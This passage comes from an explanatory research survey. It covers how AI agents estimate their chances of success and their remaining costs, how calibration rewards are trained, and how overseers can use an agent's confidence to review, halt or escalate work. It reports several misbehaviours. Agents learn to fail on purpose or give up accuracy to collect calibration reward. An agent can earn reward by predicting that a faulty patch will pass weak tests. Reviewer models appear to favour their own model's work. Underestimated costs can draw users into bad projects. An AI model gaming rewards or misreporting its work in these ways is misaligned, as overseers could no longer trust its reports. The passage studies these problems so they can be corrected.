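The study attributes this delay partly to agents abandoning one line of search for another. In one example, an agent had to find a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried combinations of clues, then rose to 85% when it found the right person. The early figures were for searches it later abandoned. On BrowseComp, one of the three question sets, agents switched searches at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. Confidence became more informative after the last switch, but an agent can't know at the time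 that a switch will be its last.

For these research tasks, letting the agent finish and retrying when its final confidence was low worked better than interrupting it midway. This is practical when a failed attempt wastes only computing time. An agent that is transferring money or changing a live database may do damage before it makes the more reliable final estimate.

### Estimating the remaining cost

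An agent also needs an estimate of C, the cost of the remaining work. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), short for "Budget-Aware Agent", tested whether agents can estimate it. The paper distinguishes an agent's internal budget, which the agent uses up by reading and writing text, from its external budget, which it uses up through its actions. The internal budget consists mainly of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes and that users usually pay for. The external budget may consist of money, time or storage space.

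The researchers recorded each run without enforcing a budget. For each turn, they then showed the same model the record up to that point, told it how much it had used and asked how much more it would need. The model replied with a range, such as 800 to 1,200 tokens, or declared the task impossible. Using recorded runs kept the resources spent on estimating separate from those spent on the task.

A range scored points only if it contained the true remaining cost R, and it scored more if it was narrow:

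score = 1 − (width of the range / R)

The formula gave higher scores to narrower ranges that contained the number of tokens needed, and the minimum score was zero. If an agent needed another 1,000 tokens, a range of 900 to 1,200 would score 0.7. A range of 500 to 1,600 would score zero because its width exceeds the number of tokens needed, and 600 to 900 would score zero because it doesn't include 1,000.

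The researchers used four environments, three with limits on computation and one with limits on other resources:

- Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can get stuck by pushing one into a corner. The limit was 2,500 tokens.
- Search-R1 has the agent answer questions that need several pieces of information. The limit was 3,500 tokens.
- SWE-bench consists of software repairs, with up to 160 turns per run.
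- Warehouse has the agent run a supply business for about five months, using demand data from a real electronics distributor. It has separate limits on money, time and storage space.

Warehouse has no natural threshold for success, so the researchers set a target for the final cash balance. They chose the targets and limits so that half of the recorded runs met them.

The models tested were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. On successful runs, their ranges usually missed the amount of resources the run went on to use. Accuracy varied from half the time for Gemini in Warehouse to never for Qwen in Search-R1. Task success correlated only weakly with the quality of the estimates (about 0.35). On SWE-bench, for example, Opus 4.7 completed 72% of its repairs and gave correct ranges 30% of the time, while GPT-5.2 Instant completed 58% and gave correct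 ranges 44% of the time.

In all 20 combinations of model and environment, estimates were too low more often than too high. Weaker models were more prone to this. Seeing more of the run changed the models' answers but did not reliably improve them. Judging after every turn instead of only the first made Gemini better at predicting success and failure on Sokoban, but made Qwen worse at it on SWE-bench.

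A simple calculation could sometimes have replaced the agent's estimate. In Warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the models' predictions with a formula that assumed resource use would continue at the average rate per turn so far. The models usually predicted storage use better, especially early in the run, but the formula often did about as well for money.

Agents also underestimate a task's cost before they begin. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models predict how many tokens they would use on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The models could first inspect the code and run preliminary commands. All eight predicted too few tokens, and the correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39. Some of this error was unavoidable because costs varied even when the same agent repeated the same task. The most expensive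 of four attempts typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much.

### Stopping when the agent sees no way forward

The models in *BAGEN* were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. This share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. By then, the usage summary would have shown that the budget was almost gone, so the models may have recognised some failures simply by calculating how little was left.

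Late recognition doesn't necessarily mean overconfidence, because the models had to either give a range or declare the task impossible. An agent with a 20% chance of success should stop if finishing costs $30 and success is worth $100, but it would be wrong to call the task impossible. Asking for a probability would have shown whether the models misjudged their chances or used "impossible" only for hopeless cases.

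Even so, Lin and colleagues calculated that a program that ended each run the first time the model said "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The saving was largest for GPT-5.2 Instant, but so was the number of runs stopped that would have succeeded.

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how much a failed run costs. Suppose half of all runs fail, a success is worth $100, and the policy saves 64% of the cost of failures but lowers the success rate by 4.2 percentage points. If a failed run costs $30, the policy saves $9.60 per task and gives up $4.20 in lost successes. If a failed run costs $5, the policy saves only $1.60 for the same loss. The savings exceed the loss when a failed run costs more than about $13, ignoring the tokens also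 saved by stopping runs that would have succeeded.

The overall figures hide large differences between environments. The table gives the range across the five models, where a false alarm means saying "impossible" during a run that went on to succeed:

| Environment | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms as a share of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0–19% | 0–1.2% |
| Sokoban | 11–48% | 0–1.5% |
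| SWE-bench | 7–51% | 0% |
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 3.9–14.8% |

Search-R1 runs were usually too short for early stopping to save much. The most encouraging result was on SWE-bench, where there were no false alarms in the 512 estimates sampled from each model. Early stopping saved the most on Warehouse, but with much greater drawbacks.

The shares of false alarms also understate how many successful runs would be stopped early. The paper describes them as shares of estimates made during successful runs, but its totals match the number of estimates made during all runs. GPT-5.2 Instant raised 176 false alarms in Warehouse, where it made about ten estimates per run, so they must have affected at least 18 of the 64 runs that would have met their targets, or 28%. That loss makes the same model's 91% saving on failed runs look much less attractive.

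Left to themselves, agents often put the most effort into tasks they fail. Bai and colleagues compared 230 tasks that all eight of their models solved with 100 that all eight failed, and found that the models generally used more tokens on the failed tasks. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used fewer than half a million extra tokens per task, while Kimi-K2 used about two million extra. Hard tasks may deserve more effort, so the extra token use was not necessarily a mistake at the time. But Bai and colleagues think the models probably lacked a reliable way to recognise an unsolvable task.

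Repeated views and edits of the same files may also be a warning sign, one that doesn't depend on the agent's opinion. When the researchers ranked an agent's four attempts at the same task by cost, the success rate rose slightly from the cheapest to the next cheapest and then levelled off. The more expensive attempts contained many more of these repetitions. A program could count them and prompt a review, although some repetition is normal in debugging.

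### Asking for a larger budget

An agent that can ask for more money should distinguish between running short and being unable to do the task. *BAGEN* grouped the two together, counting a task as impossible if the run failed or needed more than the budget allowed. Suppose success is worth $100, the remaining work will cost $50, and the agent has an 80% chance of success but only $20 left. Continuing would gain $30 on average after costs, so the agent should ask for the $30 it lacks. If its chance of success were 20%, it should stop and return the $20.

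An agent that underestimates the remaining cost will ask for more money too late. Suppose a job will cost $150, the budget is $100, and the agent always expects the remaining work to cost half of what it really will. At the start it expects to need $75, so it sees no shortage. After spending $50, it expects to need another $50, exactly what it has left. It foresees a shortage only after that, when half the budget is gone. An accurate agent would have asked before spending anything, when the user could still have declined the job at no cost.

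The same agent may also ask for more money repeatedly. If it waits until the $100 runs out, it needs $50 more but asks for only $25. When that is gone, it needs another $25 and asks for $12.50. After five requests, it has received about $48 of the $50 and still hasn't finished the task.

Small requests can make a bad investment look good. Suppose success is worth $100 and has a 40% chance. The first request for $25 appears to offer an average gain of $15, but the user should refuse it, because finishing will really cost $50 and so lose $10 on average. Once the user has paid the first $25, only $25 of work remains. If the chance is still 40%, paying for that work gains $15 on average, and the user is right to approve the next request. One underestimate of the cost can thus commit a user to a project they would have rejected given an accurate estimate. Overconfidence makes this worse, because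 the user then sees too high a chance of success as well as too low a cost.

The user can partly correct for low cost estimates by recalibrating them against the agent's earlier overruns. If the work has so far cost twice what the agent predicted, the user can double the next prediction before comparing it with the value of success. Asking the agent for a range and budgeting for its upper end would also help, but most of the ranges in *BAGEN* missed the true cost, so the upper end would often still be too low.

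Each new estimate uses tokens, and the amount varies widely between models. Bai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens predicting the cost of a task as they used doing it, while GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many on the prediction as on the task. Asking for a new forecast before every payment therefore makes sense for some agents but would be wasteful for others.

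These consequences for budget requests follow from the measured bias, but neither cost study tested them directly. Lin and colleagues replayed finished runs, so the estimates could not affect what the agent did next. Bai and colleagues collected predictions only before the work began. Neither study let an agent request more money or obtain it without permission. An experiment could give agents budgets that are sometimes too small and record when they ask for more, how much they request and whether they finish with what they receive.

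## Training agents to predict their own success

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt with a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The usual reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that succeeds with probability p then earns p on average, whatever confidence it states. For example, a failed attempt earns 0 whether the agent claimed 99% confidence or 40%. The reward also favours guessing, because an attempt with a 5% chance of success earns 0.05 on average, while declining earns 0.

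In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model had good reason to be unsure. After training, it answered 63% correctly, with a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same scores it would get by stating 100% confidence every time.

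### Rewarding accurate confidence

A proper scoring rule supplies the missing incentive. Let c be the stated confidence, and let Y be 1 for success and 0 for failure. Turning the Brier score into a reward gives

1 − (c − Y)²

If the agent succeeds with probability p, it receives 1 − (1 − c)² with probability p and 1 − c² otherwise. Its expected reward is therefore

1 − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

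Only the last term depends on c. That term is never positive and is zero when c = p, so the agent does best on average by stating its true probability of success. With a 30% chance of success, its average reward is 0.79 if it states 30%, 0.75 if it states 50% and 0.43 if it states 90%. Understating also lowers the average reward, to 0.70 if it states 0%.

Squaring the error is essential. If the reward were 1 minus the absolute difference between c and Y, an agent with a 30% chance of success would do best by stating 0%, and one with a 70% chance would do best by stating 100%.

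Used alone, the Brier reward has a loophole. An agent that fails on purpose and states 0% earns a perfect 1, more than the 0.79 it would get by trying. Damani and colleagues close the loophole by adding the usual reward for success. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), uses

Y − (c − Y)²

which has an expected value of p² − (c − p)². Stating the true probability now earns p². An agent choosing between an answer that is 30% likely to be right and one that is 70% likely earns 0.09 or 0.49, and deliberate failure earns 0.

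Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scoring rules also work if their penalties are bounded and suitably weighted. The logarithmic score, whose penalty has no limit, can fail. Under that score, an agent with a 30% chance of success would receive about −0.31 on average if it tried and reported its chance accurately, so it would get a higher reward by failing deliberately.

### Confidence in single answers

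On HotpotQA, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised the AUROC to 0.69, while accuracy fell by less than a point. Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers told the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only to 0.34. The RLCR model's calibration error was just 0.09 even when they told it to skip that reasoning.

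The improvement carried over only partly to six other sets of questions. The RLCR model's average calibration error on them was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before any training. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

As an alternative, the researchers trained a second copy of Qwen to judge the first one's answers. On HotpotQA, it ranked them nearly as well as the RLCR model ranked its own (an AUROC of 0.66 against 0.69). It did better on mathematics (0.78 against 0.67) but worse on the six other collections. So even after training, an agent's own report is not always the best forecast of its success.

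RLCR trains the confidence a model states after answering, but confidence stated in advance requires a different training target. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) had models state their confidence before and after reasoning. They scored the later estimate against whether that one answer was correct, and the earlier estimate against the share of several attempts that succeeded. If five of eight attempts succeed, the target for the earlier estimate is 62.5%.

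In-advance confidence proved hard to train. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), trains a model by comparing several of its attempts at the same question. All the attempts share one target for in-advance confidence, so if the model gives nearly the same percentage each time, the rewards hardly differ and the model learns little. In one comparison, a 30-billion-parameter model that stated its confidence only before reasoning reached a calibration error of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.508, which together mean it gave almost the same estimate for every question.

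Finlay and colleagues avoided this collapse by training the in-advance estimate alone before adding the other rewards. With both estimates, their 7-billion-parameter model reached a calibration error of 0.028 on mathematics, compared with 0.092 for RLCR. Those scores are for the estimate given after the answer, so they don't show how well the model judged its chances beforehand. They also used the same mathematics questions to choose which stage of training to report and to score it, which probably makes the result look better than it is.

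### Agents that search and run code

Tools change how confident a model is when it is wrong. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined questions that Qwen2.5-3B got wrong both with and without tools. On a set of factual questions, training the model to search for information raised its average confidence in these wrong answers from 88% to 95%. On competition mathematics, training it to run code lowered the average from 97% to 87%. The researchers suggest that a search nearly always returns something, which the agent mistakes for support, while faulty code often produces an error message.

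When Xuan and colleagues applied the RLCR reward to search agents, calibration improved but accuracy fell in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-3B's calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.09 while its accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. They call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent collects reward in a way its designers didn't intend.

The formula p² − (c − p)² suggests why this is more likely on hard tasks. An agent with a 10% chance of success earns 0.01 on average if it tries and reports that chance accurately. If it states 20%, it earns nothing on average, and if it states 30%, it loses 0.03. An agent that states more than twice its true chance would therefore do better by failing deliberately and stating 0%.

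Xuan and colleagues addressed this by making every reward for a correct answer higher than every reward for a wrong one. A correct answer earns 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − c)²], which is at least 1, and a wrong one earns −β₂c², which is at most 0. If the weights β₁ and β₂ are equal, accurate confidence still maximizes the expected reward, which is now at least 0.10 for an answer with a 10% chance of being correct. Agents trained with this reward were more accurate than conventionally trained agents, or at most a point less accurate. Calibration improved less, and Qwen2.5-3B's calibration error on the same questions fell only to 0.30.

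### Predicting the outcome of a whole episode

These search agents still rated an answer they had just given. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara of the software company SAP trained agents to predict at every step whether the whole attempt, or episode, would succeed. Scoring each step for correctness would not work well, because a long task can have many valid routes and an agent can recover from a poor move.

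The agents, built on Qwen2.5-7B, worked in three simulated environments that run entirely in text: household chores in ALFWorld, adventure games in TextWorld and shopping in WebShop. At each step the agent wrote an action, followed by a number from 0 to 100 for its chance of eventual success. The main experiment used online training, in which the agent learns from its own new attempts. One round went as follows:

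1. The agent made six attempts at each of four tasks, with up to 30 steps per attempt.
2. Each attempt ended in success or failure, and every step in it received that outcome as its label Y.
3. Each step earned the Brier reward 1 − (c − Y)², plus small rewards for writing the number in the right format and for spreading out the estimates.
4. GRPO compared each attempt's outcome, and each step's reward, with the average for the six attempts, and adjusted the agent accordingly.

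Suppose two of the six attempts succeed. A step at which the agent stated 80% receives a Brier reward of 0.96 in a successful attempt and 0.36 in a failed one. All six attempts start from the same situation, so the agent maximizes its opening reward across them by estimating 33%, their success rate. The agent went through 120 such rounds.

Hathidara also tried offline training, which uses recorded attempts. The untrained agent played each game once, and the recordings were cut into partial histories labelled with the final outcome. For each history, the agent in training wrote eight possible next steps with confidence estimates. It earned reward for repeating the recorded action, using the right format and predicting the recorded outcome. It never saw the results of its own actions, so it was in effect learning to judge the untrained agent's attempts.

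### How much the step number explains

Offline training raised the AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Among the tenth of steps with the highest confidence, success was about 4.3 times as common as average, up from 1.1 to 1.6 times before training. But a simple formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output also predicted outcomes well:

| Environment | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | Step number and length alone | After training, with their influence removed |
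|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

Successful attempts end when the agent reaches the goal, while failing ones tend to run longer. A late step therefore probably belongs to a failure, so an agent could score well just by lowering its confidence over the course of an attempt. The last column shows that the trained agents had learned more than this, though only modestly more in ALFWorld, since the untrained agents scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on the same measure.

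Even before training, the model's word probabilities were more evenly spread in attempts that would later fail. This spread alone predicted outcomes with an AUROC of 0.74 in ALFWorld, 0.67 in TextWorld and 0.81 in WebShop. An operator with access to those probabilities could have ranked ALFWorld steps better without any training. Training made the spread a worse-than-chance predictor in TextWorld and WebShop.

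The exact form of the confidence reward made little difference to how well the estimates ranked successes above failures. On WebShop, six versions, including the plain-distance reward that pushes estimates towards 0% or 100%, gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88. But AUROC measures only ranking, so these results don't show that an improper scoring rule would give usable probabilities.

### What the online agent learned

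The online experiment in ALFWorld used four versions of the confidence reward. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before (19% to 20%). Hathidara points out that much of the drop in calibration error came from learning the base rate. Failed attempts contain more steps than successful ones, so only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. Average confidence fell toward that rate, from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The Brier scores over all steps, 0.044 to 0.054, were about what an agent would get by always stating the base rate.

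The reward itself caused some of the remaining error. Two of the four versions added 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), where c is the agent's stated confidence, to keep estimates away from 0% and 100%. With this term, an agent whose true chance of success is p maximizes its expected reward by stating (p + 0.2)/1.4, so an agent with a 6% chance should state about 19%. Average confidence in these two versions was 16%, and their calibration errors were about twice those of the other two.

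The agents' predictions in the first three steps are better evidence that they had learned to tell likely successes from failures, because the step number predicts nothing that early. The AUROC for these steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, while an agent trained only to use the right format reached 0.71. Of the tenth of these steps where the agents were most confident, 56% to 66% led to success, up from 49%.

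Hathidara examined whether the gain came from knowing which tasks the agent usually fails or from noticing that one attempt at a task is going worse than another. The improvement was in the first. When Hathidara compared only successful and failed attempts at the same task, the AUROC over the early steps was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 afterwards. None of the versions met the preset criterion for improvement, but few tasks had both outcomes, so the comparison could have missed a small gain.

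Knowing which tasks it fails helps an agent decide which tasks to accept, but not whether to abandon an attempt and start the task over. The decision to start over depends on what is wrong with the current attempt.

Even for choosing tasks, training helped mainly by providing useful information earlier. In a test without random sampling, the untrained agent stated exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks, but after some feedback it could rank tasks well. If an operator had kept only the half of the tasks with the highest average confidence over the first three steps, the success rate would have been 36% with the untrained agent and 35% to 36% with the trained ones. At the first step, training raised the AUROC from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, which is useful when even starting a task takes a lot of resources.

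Hathidara repeated the online experiment by training a new agent in TextWorld. Task success rose from 15% to 26%. On tasks with both successful and failed attempts, the agent also became better at telling them apart during the first three steps, but its average AUROC was still only 0.51. An agent trained only on the format reached 0.52, so the confidence reward may not have caused this improvement. In live WebShop, success was too rare to measure any effect. Every online result comes from a single training run.

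### Training agents to forecast costs

In *BAGEN*, Lin and colleagues trained small models to forecast the resources needed to finish a task or declare it impossible. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate correct example outputs, and then reinforcement learning.

On Sokoban, supervised training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at judging feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model already had this ability and only needed to learn to express it. Accuracy alone can't establish that, because a model that always answered "impossible" would also reach 90% if nine in ten cases were impossible.

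Predicting how many more tokens a task would need was harder. On feasible tasks, the share of the model's ranges that contained the true number rose from 10.5% to 47% after both stages. Wider ranges in the example outputs made the model's ranges more likely to contain the true number, but less precise. When the examples used ranges as wide as 10% of the remaining tokens, only 26% of the model's ranges contained the true number. Ranges of 1,000 tokens raised this above 90%, but the midpoint of a typical range was then wrong by 170%.

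Without the supervised stage, reinforcement learning collapsed, and the model labelled every task impossible or produced replies in an invalid format. Hathidara's agents and the main RLCR models learned without a supervised stage, perhaps because a single percentage is simpler to produce than a cost range.

Starting with supervised training can also do harm. In the mathematics experiment by Damani and colleagues, it improved calibration but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 51% to 44%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that trains the model on the confidence in every example but on the answer only when it is correct, so the model doesn't learn to repeat mistakes.

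### Whether the gains carry over to frontier agents

All the agents in these experiments were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how their results would change with scale. The AUROC of Hathidara's one larger agent, with 14 billion parameters, rose from 0.70 to 0.73, but the uncertainty interval for the gain includes zero.

The evidence from single answers is more encouraging. Finlay and colleagues found that RLCR gave their 30-billion-parameter model an AUROC of 0.81 on mathematics, compared with 0.53 after ordinary training. This gain was slightly larger than the one in their 7-billion-parameter model. The argument for the scoring rule also applies to models of any size, and developers who already train agents on repeated attempts can use the outcomes of those attempts as labels for confidence.

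Transfer to different tasks may be a greater obstacle than size. Finlay and colleagues trained two models for calibration on mathematics alone, then tested them on obscure factual questions. Both answered only about 5% correctly, with calibration errors of 0.30 and 0.40. When Lin and colleagues trained cost estimators on either Sokoban or question answering and tested them on the other, the estimators received only 17% to 36% as much reward as on their original task.

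Even after both stages of training on SWE-bench, a software repair benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B gave a valid reply only 53% of the time and judged feasibility correctly in 29% of cases. A stronger model might easily give valid replies, but it would still need enough completed repairs to learn from, and each long repair gives only one outcome.

Training also depends on a program that can distinguish success from failure. Xuan and colleagues note that correctness is harder to define for long reports and open-ended plans. If the program can wrongly count a failure as a success, the scoring rule rewards an agent for predicting the program's output, not whether the work is correct. For example, if a faulty patch is certain to pass the available tests, the agent earns the most reward by estimating a 100% chance of success.

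## Using an agent's self-assessment in human oversight

A person who oversees an agent can use its stated percentage confidence to decide which tasks to delegate, when the agent must ask before acting, which finished work to check and when to halt a run. Some of these decisions depend on whether the percentages are accurate, and others only on whether they are higher for tasks the agent is more likely to complete.

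Suppose a reviewer has time to check 30 of an agent's 100 patches. The best choice is the 30 in which the agent has the least confidence, and only discrimination matters for this purpose. Even an agent with badly inflated percentages can lead the reviewer to the faulty patches if it ranks all 100 well. A manager who wants to know how many patches will fail next month, in order to hire enough reviewers, needs calibration but doesn't need the agent to distinguish good patches from faulty ones.

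A fixed cut-off, such as accepting every patch the agent rates above 90%, works only if the ratings have both calibration and discrimination. If they are poorly calibrated, the overseer doesn't know how many faulty patches will get through. A calibrated agent that can't tell good patches from faulty ones gives them all about the same rating, so the cut-off accepts nearly every patch or almost none.

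| Decision | Rule | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating a task | Delegate if in-advance confidence exceeds c/(r + c) | Both, or discrimination alone for picking the most promising of several tasks |
| Making the agent ask | Ask if confidence is below a threshold set by the costs of help and of a mistake | Both |
| Choosing what a person reviews | Check the lowest-rated work first | Discrimination if the number of checks is fixed, both if highly rated work skips review |
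| Halting a run | Halt if confidence is below the cost of the remaining work divided by the value of success | Both, at every stage of the run |

### Reviewing finished work

Kaddour and colleagues point out that good after-the-fact estimates would let an overseer accept highly rated patches automatically and send the rest to a person, while poor estimates would make this dangerous. In their experiment, an agent reviewed each finished patch without seeing test results. It estimated how likely the patch was to be correct, either directly (the standard version) or after being required to search for bugs, edge cases and gaps (the adversarial version).

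| Model | Success rate | Mean estimate, standard | Mean estimate, adversarial | Brier score, standard | Brier score, adversarial | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

(The adversarial means are the sum of the success rate and the overconfidence.)

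Adversarial review improved every model's Brier score, but all three would still have scored better by stating their overall success rate for every patch.

Seeing the finished patch did not help the standard reviewers tell good work from bad. Their AUROC was lower than that of the advance estimates for all three models (0.58 against 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.51 against 0.53 for Gemini and 0.55 against 0.64 for Claude). None of these differences is statistically significant, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. On the dark-mode repair described earlier, confidence rose from 45% in advance to 82% after the reviewer read the patch, which was wrong.

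A reviewer that searches for bugs can find a flaw that a standard reviewer misses. One failed patch for Open Library, an online book catalogue, added a missing identifier to the list of fields that the program retrieves. The standard reviewer gave this small, sensible-looking change an 85% chance of success. The adversarial reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out of its output, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

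Across the three models, 72% of failing patches received an estimate of 0.7 or higher under standard review, compared with 45% under adversarial review. At the models' pooled success rate, 28 of every 100 patches are sound and 72 are faulty (the match with the 72% above is a coincidence). An overseer who automatically accepted every patch with an estimate of 0.7 or higher would therefore accept about 52 faulty patches (0.72 × 72) under standard review and about 32 (0.45 × 72) under adversarial review.

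Adversarial review cost $0.52 per patch and standard review $0.23. For 100 patches, the extra $29 keeps out about 20 faulty ones, at roughly $1.50 each, which is cheap if a faulty patch would take a programmer even a few minutes to deal with. But adversarial review still accepts 32 faulty patches, which is too many. Even if it also accepted all 28 sound ones, more than half of the accepted patches would be faulty.

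### Lower estimates or better ones

A reviewer can let fewer faulty patches through simply by giving every patch a lower estimate. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far adversarial review lowered the estimates for failing and for passing patches:

| Model | Drop on failing patches | Drop on passing patches | AUROC, standard | AUROC, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 12 points | 11 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
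| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 points | 5 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 points | 8 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Searching for bugs did not make GPT-5.2-Codex any better at identifying faulty patches, but it may have helped Claude. Gemini's confidence, like Claude's, fell more on the patches that failed, though chance could explain both results (p = 0.18 for Gemini).

Even an AUROC of 0.64 would help a reviewer modestly. If the ratings of sound and faulty patches followed bell curves of equal width, a reviewer who checked the 30 lowest-rated of the 100 patches would find about 25 faulty ones. Checking 30 at random would find about 22, because most of the patches are faulty.

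Where the only problem is that estimates are too high, Platt scaling corrects them more cheaply and more exactly than a second review. It replaces a stated confidence s with

1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

where a and b are numbers chosen to fit past results. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this brought the calibration error of the standard estimates down to 0.01, while adversarial review left it at 0.30.

The error would probably be larger than 0.01 in use. Kaddour and colleagues mention neither held-out tasks nor cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly fit a correction on part of the data and test it on the rest. If they fitted and scored the curve on the same 100 tasks, a tiny error was almost guaranteed. The usual fitting method makes the average corrected estimate equal the success rate on the tasks used for the fit. The curve is also nearly flat when the original estimates rank tasks as weakly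 as these did, so almost every corrected estimate is close to 35%, leaving little room for error within the bins.

With 100 tasks, the standard error of the success rate is about five percentage points, so an overseer who applied the same curve to new tasks of the same kind should expect an error of several points, still far below 30. But if the new tasks were harder and the agent solved only 15% of them, the corrected estimates would be about 20 points too high.

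Platt scaling also doesn't make automatic acceptance practical. Nearly all of the corrected estimates are around 0.35, so few patches, if any, would reach 0.7, and a person would have to check almost everything. Checking them is the right decision given what the reviewer knows about the patches, but it means that automatic acceptance would save almost no labour.

### Asking another model

Agreement between several models may not mean that the work is safe to delegate. When the three models predicted success or failure in advance, they agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. After adversarial review, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those agreements were correct. An overseer who accepted every agreed verdict and personally examined the other tasks would therefore have accepted a wrong verdict on about 76 of 100 tasks using the advance predictions, and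 about 27 using the predictions after review. However, the overseer would have had to examine 56 tasks after review instead of 13.

These figures compare forecasts made before the work with reviews made after it, so the timing may account for some of the difference. Each model also judged an agent built on itself, so if one agent can fix a bug and another can't, the correct forecasts for the two agents differ. Kaddour and colleagues don't say what counts as a correct agreement on tasks where the agents' results differed.

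A reviewer from another company's model family is not always stricter. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave patches by its own model an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's patches 51%, which Kaddour and colleagues interpret as a preference for its own work. But Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, giving them 91% and its own 72%. GPT's agent succeeded more often in the main experiment, so both reviewers may have recognised better patches. Both reviewers were overconfident about both models' patches.

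Combining estimates made before and after the task can help, but the best way to combine them depends on their use. Taking the lower estimate reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude, so it suits decisions based on a fixed cut-off. Taking the higher estimate raised GPT's AUROC to 0.68, the best of any method for that model, but also raised its overconfidence to 44 points. The higher estimate might therefore help a reviewer choose which patches to check first, but it would be a bad guide to which ones to accept unchecked. Kaddour and colleagues suggest using estimates made before the task to assign work and adversarial review to decide on submissions, though they haven't tested the two together.

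### When the agent must ask

An overseer can also have the agent hand over a task partway through. The threshold given earlier, one minus the ratio of the cost of help to the cost of an error, applies when whoever takes over is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops this assumption. In its model, a junior agent can pass a question to a more capable senior agent, which is right with probability q. Each further step by the junior costs κ, handing over costs γ, and a wrong final answer costs L.

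Let B be the junior's chance of being right and n the number of steps it has left. Finishing alone costs κn + (1 − B)L on average, while handing over costs γ + (1 − q)L. If the junior must choose now between these two options, it should hand over when

B < q − (γ − κn)/L

Suppose a wrong answer costs $100, handing over costs $10 and the junior has finished its work, so that n is 0. With a senior who is always right, the junior should hand over below 90% confidence. If the senior is right 70% of the time, the threshold falls to 60%. The same holds when a person takes over. Asking for help is worth less when the helper makes mistakes. (In the full model the junior can also continue for a step and decide later, which is useful if its confidence will become more accurate.)

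Telling agents how much worse an error is than an escalation is a weak way to make them follow such a rule. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and measured how often they correctly chose to act or escalate, counting an error as four times as bad as an escalation. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly 62% of the time without being told this weighting, 64% when told, and 79% when it could also reason at length. GPT-5-mini chose correctly 65% of the time without the weighting, 76% with it, and 87% when it also reasoned more.

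Training worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen on written examples of the calculation, in which it read off the accuracy, worked out the expected cost of an error and compared it with the cost of escalating. Afterwards, it chose correctly in all but one borderline case, even for a type of decision absent from its training. But it had not learned to estimate its accuracy. When the researchers withheld that figure, the model made one up, and its share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. An overseer with records of an agent's past accuracy could supply the figure, or have a program enforce the threshold from outside, as in RiskEval.

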